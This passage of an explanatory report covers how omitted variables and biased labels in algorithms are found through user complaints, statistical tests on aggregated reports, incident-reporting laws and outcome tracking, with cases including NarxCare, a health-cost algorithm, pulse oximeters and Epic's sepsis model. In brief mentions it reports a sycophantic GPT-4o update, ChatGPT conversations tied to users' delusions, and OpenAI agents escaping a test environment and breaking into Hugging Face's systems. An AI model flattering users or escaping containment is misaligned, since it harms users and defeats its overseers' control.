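The dogs' prescriptions probably raised Kathryn's scores, but this hasn't been proven. She also took a benzodiazepine herself, and combining benzodiazepines with opioids is a known overdose risk. In a 2024 New York Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the same reporter wrote only that the dogs' prescriptions seemed to have raised her score. Appriss, the company that then ran NarxCare, told WIRED that it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to drive up a score.

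An auditor who checked the score against the registry might have found that the program had counted every prescription correctly. The registry held a possible proxy for whether a prescription was for a pet, because an auditor could have looked up which prescribers were vets, but someone first had to think of pets, as Kathryn had reason to.

Some states now separate pets' prescriptions from their owners'. According to Minnesota PMP's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who dispenses a controlled drug for an animal must mark the prescription as veterinary, and the owner's risk scores exclude it. The summary at the top of the owner's report still includes it in the number of prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies, so a hurried doctor could still get the wrong impression. North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, also excludes pets' prescriptions from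 the scores. It is unclear whether complaints like Kathryn's influenced either rule.

Marking animals' prescriptions fixes only this one omission. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that NarxCare treats paying in cash and travelling far for treatment as warning signs, although poor patients may do so because they lack insurance or a nearby doctor. Appriss told WIRED that it did not use distance, but one of its blog posts said it did. A patient could explain a cash payment, but the registry has no field for the explanation.

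Kathryn could investigate only because people had mentioned the scores to her. Elizabeth Amirault, a patient in Indiana, learned of hers the same way. In August 2022 a nurse practitioner told her that it was too high for him to give her narcotics, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. If he had simply refused, she would have had no reason to suspect a program. The 2,000 indebted tenants are in a worse position, because they never applied for the city's grant and so wouldn't know that a program had passed them over.

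### Audits that users start

Most formal audits start from an expert's idea of what might go wrong. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) gave a name to audits that start when an ordinary user notices something odd. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. One involved Twitter's automatic cropping program, which the company had tested for bias before using it. When a man posted a picture of a video call with a Black colleague, the program showed only the lighter-skinned man who had posted it. Other users tried the program on new pictures and confirmed or challenged one another's findings.

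In another case, Booking.com users noticed that hotels' ratings did not match what they expected. They had few ways to talk to each other on the site, and most acted alone. A researcher who had also stumbled on the problem later carried out a formal audit, which gave firmer evidence.

Shen and colleagues argue that experts miss such faults because they lack the relevant background or cannot foresee how people will use a system. They cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from a program that captions images. After release, users told the team that the program was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

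These are good examples of users finding what experts had missed, but the researchers found them through their own knowledge, the news and social media, which would rarely include cases where a user noticed a fault and nobody listened. The Twitter users contributed by looking for the right thing in the pictures, which already contained everything they needed, so they did not supply a missing fact.

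In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to organise this kind of work. They built a website where people could compare the outputs of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, and had 45 university students use it. On the report form, students described what they had seen, who it might harm and how a corrected image would look. They could also tag the type of harm and the affected group, or add a tag if none fitted.

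The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared images from different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The researchers then had 84 other people check the reports, and showed the results to ten professionals who evaluate such systems. The professionals found the results useful and could imagine using the method in their own work.

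The website also offered examples of known faults. Students who viewed more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations on what they had seen. Examples may therefore increase the number of reports without revealing many new variables. Asking people about their own lives looks like a more promising way to find new variables. In an earlier trial, 10 of the 11 users drew on their personal experience only after the researchers told them to.

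Users also overlook faults in systems they trust. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops where 21 people examined a Wikipedia search engine. Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a simple keyword-matching program and got poor results. They then got much better results from a neural program that ranked pages by meaning, but still noticed that its doctors were mostly European men. They also wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a bad result.

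For the last task, the researchers tampered with the neural program's results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. They inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into the entry for a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine, and grew suspicious only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust the program had earned in the earlier task. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or unfamiliarity with such tampering could also explain the participants' slowness to notice.

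Even a good report may be hard for a developer to use. Four professionals interviewed by Park and colleagues wanted to know which areas an audit had covered, and whether they could reproduce a failure after trying to fix it. A failure is easy to reproduce when the fault is in the text or the image. But the man who injects insulin might report that his fasting plan made him ill. A developer who enters his original request again will get the same sensible plan and, if the report doesn't mention the insulin, may close the case.

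### From single complaints to patterns

The developer might take more notice if 50 people who use insulin reported the same thing. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that somebody collect reports about one system, combine them over time and act when a pattern appears. They knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI systems.

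Many complaint systems handle each case separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but the bank can answer each complaint without anyone checking what the complaints have in common. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation resulting from the complaints, although academics who analysed them together have found worrying trends.

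Social media combine reports crudely, through likes and reposts, which favour faults that make a funny or shocking post. Users' mockery of the sycophantic GPT-4o update spread widely, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because long personal stories do not look like evidence of a general fault, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

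Incident databases keep a more permanent record, though most of their entries are news stories about many different systems. Kathryn's story is in the AI Incident Database as part of *Incident 172*. The entry's summary mentions unvalidated scores, bias against women and Black patients, criminal records and a genetic test, but not pets. A program using a standard set of categories classified the incident as a "lack of capability or robustness" that was unintentional and occurred after deployment. A researcher who searched the summaries and categories for animals' prescriptions would miss the incident, because the dogs appear only in the full text of the news articles, which the database also keeps.

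The articles therefore included the omitted variable, but whoever summarised them left it out. A free-text field for what the reporter thinks the system got wrong, kept in the reporter's own words, would help preserve such details.

### A statistical test for reports

Even with many reports, it can be hard to tell whether a system is harming one group more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have been affected. If 10% of a bank's loan applicants are under 25, but 25% of the people who report an unfair refusal are, young applicants are overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 2.5.

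The bank may be treating them worse, or they may simply complain more readily. Let *k* be the overrepresentation, and let *b* be the number of reports per case of harm in the group, divided by the same number for all applicants. Then

relative risk = *k* / *b*

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If young applicants file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm, their risk is at least 2.5/1.25, or twice the average. If they file 2.5 times as many, their risk is only average. The reports do not reveal *b*, so the analyst has to assume a limit for it.

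A related calculation allows for people who report without having suffered the harm. Let *t* be the reporting rate of the group's harmed members and *f* that of its unharmed members, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. If a share *h* of the group suffers harm, then *k* = *th* + *f*(1 − *h*), which gives

*h* = (*k* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With *k* = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, half of the group has been harmed. If *f* is 1.5 instead, the same reports are compatible with no harm.

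Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who checks the figures after each one will eventually see a striking result by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks. In their most practical version, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group were overrepresented by exactly the permitted factor.

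Suppose the group is 10% of the population and the permitted factor is 2, so up to 20% of reports may come from it. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it does not. If the group files 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the analyst should expect no gain. If it files 40%, $1 typically grows to $290 in about 56 reports. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most one in 290. An analyst who follows 29 groups and raises the alarm at $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm. The actual test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

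### Results for vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first tried the betting test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. American patients, health workers and manufacturers send such reports to a national database. The test covered 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a permitted factor of 2. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

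This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis. At the time, that clue would have had to come from doctors' accounts of individual cases. The researchers also had to estimate how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine, because the government published separate figures for age and sex.

Their second test used records of mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated reports for about 183,000 refused applicants under three assumptions about who would complain. The table shows the average results of the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

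| Who reports a refusal | Permitted factor | Reports before first alarm | Relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| Every refused applicant | 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
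| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 1.8 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups at real risk even when most reports came from people the bank might reasonably have refused. A higher permitted factor guards against flagging groups just because they complain more readily, but here it required roughly 10 to 25 times as many reports. A quicker test was less reliable. With a permitted factor of 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with poor finances, it flagged groups whose relative risk averaged only 1.05.

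The test is poor at detecting harm to people who seldom complain. Suppose a group is 10% of the population but files only 8% of the reports. The test would not flag it. But if its members file half as many reports per case of harm as the average person, their risk of harm is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 times the average.

The test also requires the analyst to define groups from recorded characteristics. The vaccine database had no information on race, so Dai and colleagues could not test for differences by race. An omitted variable poses the same problem. Suppose a regulator receives 200 complaints about an opioid score, and 30 people, or 15%, mention a pet's prescription. If 1% of all patients have a pet on such drugs, these patients are overrepresented among the complaints by a factor of 15, and their risk is at least three times the average even if they complain five times as readily. If 15% of all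 patients have such a pet, the complaints are no evidence of extra risk.

Complaints alone cannot supply that percentage, because they provide a numerator but no denominator. The regulator would need a survey of patients or figures from vets, but once complaints have mentioned pets, it at least knows to ask about them.

### When the law requires a report

Companies sometimes have to report a harm even if the victim never complains. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of them.

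A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so harm from an omitted variable could qualify. But the provider has to suspect that its system played a part. If the clinic's program counted as high-risk and a bus rider died after missing an appointment, the provider would see one missed appointment among the 10% it had predicted. A false welfare debt might not qualify unless it breached somebody's fundamental rights.

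Dai and colleagues note that Articles 85 and 87 of the Act also deal with reports from individuals. Another provision requires organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems in decisions about them. This would help someone in Amirault's position if it applied to her.

California's SB 53 is much narrower. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The duty did not apply even when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An injury to the man with the fasting plan would almost certainly not qualify either, because an injury to one person counts only if it results from a loss of control over the model or from tampering with or theft of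 its weights.

The American rules for medical devices come closer to covering omitted variables. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and the rules list inadequate design among the possible causes, so harm from a program that lacked a necessary input could be reportable. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again, but a program with no field for a fact may be working as specified, in which case the omission may not count as a malfunction.

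These duties apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices. In 2023 petitioners asked the agency to remove NarxCare from the market as a misbranded device, and it rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*. The FDA publishes the reports on regulated devices in a database called MAUDE, to which patients and doctors can also contribute. The agency warns against using MAUDE to calculate how often a device causes harm, because many events go unreported and the database does not record how many people used each device.

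## Tracking what happened to people afterwards

Complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and chose to report it, whereas outcome tracking follows everyone a system dealt with, using measurements the system did not produce. At the clinic, an auditor could look up which of the 1,000 patients went into hospital over the next year, including bus riders who never complained.

The measurement has to be independent of the labels because a system's outputs can match faulty labels perfectly, as the delivery firm's program matched the supervisor's unfair ratings of women. Counting the parcels each worker delivered on time might expose the problem, but adding more workers rated by the same supervisor would not.

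### An algorithm that predicted health costs

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. The researchers had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished.

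The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's costs and health records for the year it predicted. They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used test results for blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

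| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its scores with patients' costs, because Black and White patients with similar scores had costs within about 4% of each other. The problem appears only in measures of health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

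Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which can make it hard to reach a doctor even with insurance, and discrimination within the health system or mistrust of it. Suppose two people each have four chronic conditions. One sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs to the dollar will still rank the second person as less in need of help.

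The researchers simulated swaps at the threshold to measure the effect on selection. They replaced a White patient just above it with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient was sicker, and stopped when the two were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody can predict perfectly. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

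Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

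The blindness here was incidental, in Bajaj's sense, because the hospital already held the health records and the algorithm received diagnoses as inputs. But the count of chronic conditions depends partly on access to care, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the true gap in health was wider than the one the researchers measured.

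### Label bias and the choice of inputs

Label bias occurs when the recorded label differs systematically from the outcome people care about. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, point out that fairness measures compare groups on a target but do not test whether the target is adequate. For instance, a diagnosis label may reflect how often doctors tested a group rather than how often its members were ill.

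*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an omitted variable to the system, the obvious remedy, can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is biased.

Their main example is crime, where the label is an arrest. Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each. In both, half the people have an 80% chance of offending in any year, and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest half of all offenders in district A but only a tenth in district B. The table tracks the people police did not arrest this year.

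| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested this year | 750 | 950 |
| Of these, will offend next year | 330 (44%) | 466 (49%) |
| Of these, police will arrest next year | 165 (22%) | 47 (5%) |

A program trained on arrests, with district as an input, will give these people a risk of 22% in A and 5% in B, although those in A are slightly less likely to offend. Without the district, it would give them all the same risk. It would then predict arrests less accurately, but it would no longer rate the people less likely to offend as the higher risk.

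In the general rule, X stands for the inputs already in the model, Z for a proposed new input, Y for the true outcome and Y′ for the label. Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is related to Y and Y′ in opposite directions. They should also leave it out if it is related only to Y′. The proof measures accuracy by average squared error and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with Z.

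To apply the rule, a developer has to know how Z relates to the true outcome, which is usually unrecorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate offending. For health, they used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had.

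An auditor who finds a missing input should therefore check whether the label accurately records what the program is meant to predict before recommending that the developer add the input. Adding transport should help at the clinic, where the labels "attended" and "missed" are accurate.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Outcome tracking can also expose errors in a measurement that other systems treat as correct. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment can affect the reading, but the basic device has no input for it. A blood sample from an artery measures oxygen directly.

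In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. For readings of 92% to 96%, they counted how often the true oxygen level was below 88%, a shortage the oximeter had missed.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| One Michigan hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

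The oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. An auditor with only the oximeter's readings would have seen an acceptable number in each missed case. The study had no measurements of skin colour and used race as a proxy.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, filled that gap by measuring skin tone with an instrument. They tested five oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

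A difference that small can matter because the scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. A patient whose true level is 92% would call a doctor if the device read 94%, but not if it read 95%. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with dark skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for those with light skin. These readings came from critically ill patients, so the figures may differ for people at home.

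The evidence on harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review of studies of undetected low blood oxygen, found that patients with the problem generally fared worse, but that there was too little evidence to conclude firmly whether the effects on their health differed by race. To find out, researchers would need to track patients' treatment and recovery as well as analyze their blood samples.

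The FDA has acted slowly. It warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation was one of several factors that could affect the accuracy of oximeters, and it issued draft guidance on testing in January 2025, according to its page *Pulse Oximeters*. The draft recommends at least 150 participants spread across three groups of skin tone, Healthcare Dive reports, whereas the 2013 guidance recommended at least ten people, two of them with dark skin. The earlier recommendation was also voluntary. A Johns Hopkins study described by Sleep Review found that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. The new guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a second-tier priority for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

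Other measurements can inherit the error. Doctors often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events visible in airflow measurements, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer among Black participants than among White ones. An auditor who checked a sleep apnoea program against oxygen-based scores would be using a label with the same fault.

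### The Epic sepsis model

An outside check can also reveal a failure that has little to do with an omitted variable. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model to predict sepsis.

Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Epic's information sheet had given 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich's *Research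 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers considered this imprecise and used clinical criteria.

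Timing was another problem, because the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors are already treating 70 of them. The model flags 65 of those 70 and five of the other 30. It has caught 70% of all the cases, but only 17% of the untreated ones, where doctors could have learned something new from an alert. When a later study restricted the model to data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

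These explanations do not require a missing fact about the patients. The hospital had recorded when doctors ordered antibiotics, and an auditor only had to account for those times. An unrecorded symptom may also have contributed, but neither study identifies one.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version at the same health systems. The new version's range was still 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

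False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score.

The result still depends on which definition of sepsis is used as the label. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the second version's accuracy and warning time varied considerably between definitions. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

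### When a decision determines whose outcome is known

Wong and colleagues counted a case of sepsis only if somebody had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out every patient whose sepsis went untreated. They checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. But if doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, that check would leave out the missed cases too.

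The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Doctors test the 200 who look most ill and find that 60 have a disease. Forty of the 800 untested patients also have it, so the true rate is 10%. An auditor who treats the untested patients as healthy will estimate the rate at 6%, and one who assumes they resemble the tested patients will estimate it at 30%.

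The tested patients are unrepresentative because the doctors responded to how people looked, which the record doesn't include. An auditor could correct for this by testing a random 200 of the other 800 patients, and would expect to find about ten cases, which implies about 40 among the 800. Random testing is reasonable for a blood test but much harder to justify for bail, where a court would have to release some people it considered dangerous to find out what they would do. Without such a sample, the auditor can only calculate bounds or make assumptions about how different the unobserved people might be, as with rejected loan applicants.

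### When people care about more than the measured outcome

Even a complete and accurate record of an outcome may cover only one of the things that matter. A program may then appear to make better decisions than people because it is judged on that outcome alone, while they were weighing several. Kleinberg and colleagues called this error omitted payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of American bail decisions.

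Suppose a judge releases 300 of 400 defendants, of whom 45 miss their court date and three attack somebody. A program that predicts only missed court dates would release a different 300, of whom 30 would miss court and nine would attack somebody. An auditor who tracks only attendance would report that the program cut missed court dates by a third, and would miss that three times as many defendants attacked somebody.

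This differs from label bias because the attendance record is accurate and attendance matters. The auditor needs to ask judges, defendants and victims what else is at stake and measure that too, since better attendance records would not help. These groups may disagree about how much each outcome should count, as with the five-year limit in the British liver score.

### When the system changes the outcome

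A useful warning can look wrong afterwards if people act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases. The record then shows 10 serious illnesses among 100 alerts, so an auditor could mistake the 20 prevented cases for false alarms.

An alert can also appear accurate because of the care it prompts. If a doctor responds to it by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the patient has met part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large distortion less likely.

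Running a model silently, so that it calculates scores but nobody sees them, avoids the problem. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A silent test can't show whether alerts help patients, but researchers could test this by randomly assigning some wards to receive alerts and comparing deaths. The four-system study shows that the second version predicts better, but it was not designed to measure the effect on deaths.

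### Delay, cost and privacy

Outcome tracking is often slow. Pulse oximeters went on sale in the 1980s, but the large comparison didn't come until 2020. The English study took more than two years to collect its readings, even though its patients already had tubes in their arteries for routine blood samples. Taking arterial blood from healthy volunteers or people at home would have been harder and more intrusive.

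Privacy rules also limit who can repeat the work. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, so they released artificial data with similar statistical patterns. In the sepsis study, each health system analysed its own patients and shared only the results. These arrangements protect patients, but they make it harder for an outsider to look for a variable that the original researchers did not consider.

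More of these checks are appearing for medical software. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) includes a model that predicts missed appointments, as the clinic's program does. The review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, and no model had an average ranking accuracy above 79%, according to TechTarget. The models generally did worse than Epic had reported. These studies compare predictions with recorded events, so they would not reveal the harm to a patient who became sicker after losing an appointment.

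Taylor reports that the FDA's top priorities for the coming year include final guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices throughout their use and draft guidance on generative AI. Guidance could encourage manufacturers to follow patients after a product goes on sale, but the oximeter guidance shows that they may ignore voluntary recommendations.

Tracking outcomes is even harder for general chatbots. If one health conversation in 10,000 led to a hospital visit, a sample as large as the 15,555 donated ChatGPT conversations would contain only one or two such cases on average. Researchers would need far more people, and their permission to link conversations to medical records. The hospital record of the man who injects insulin may show a dangerous fall in blood sugar without mentioning the chatbot, so somebody would have to connect the record with his chat log or ask him.
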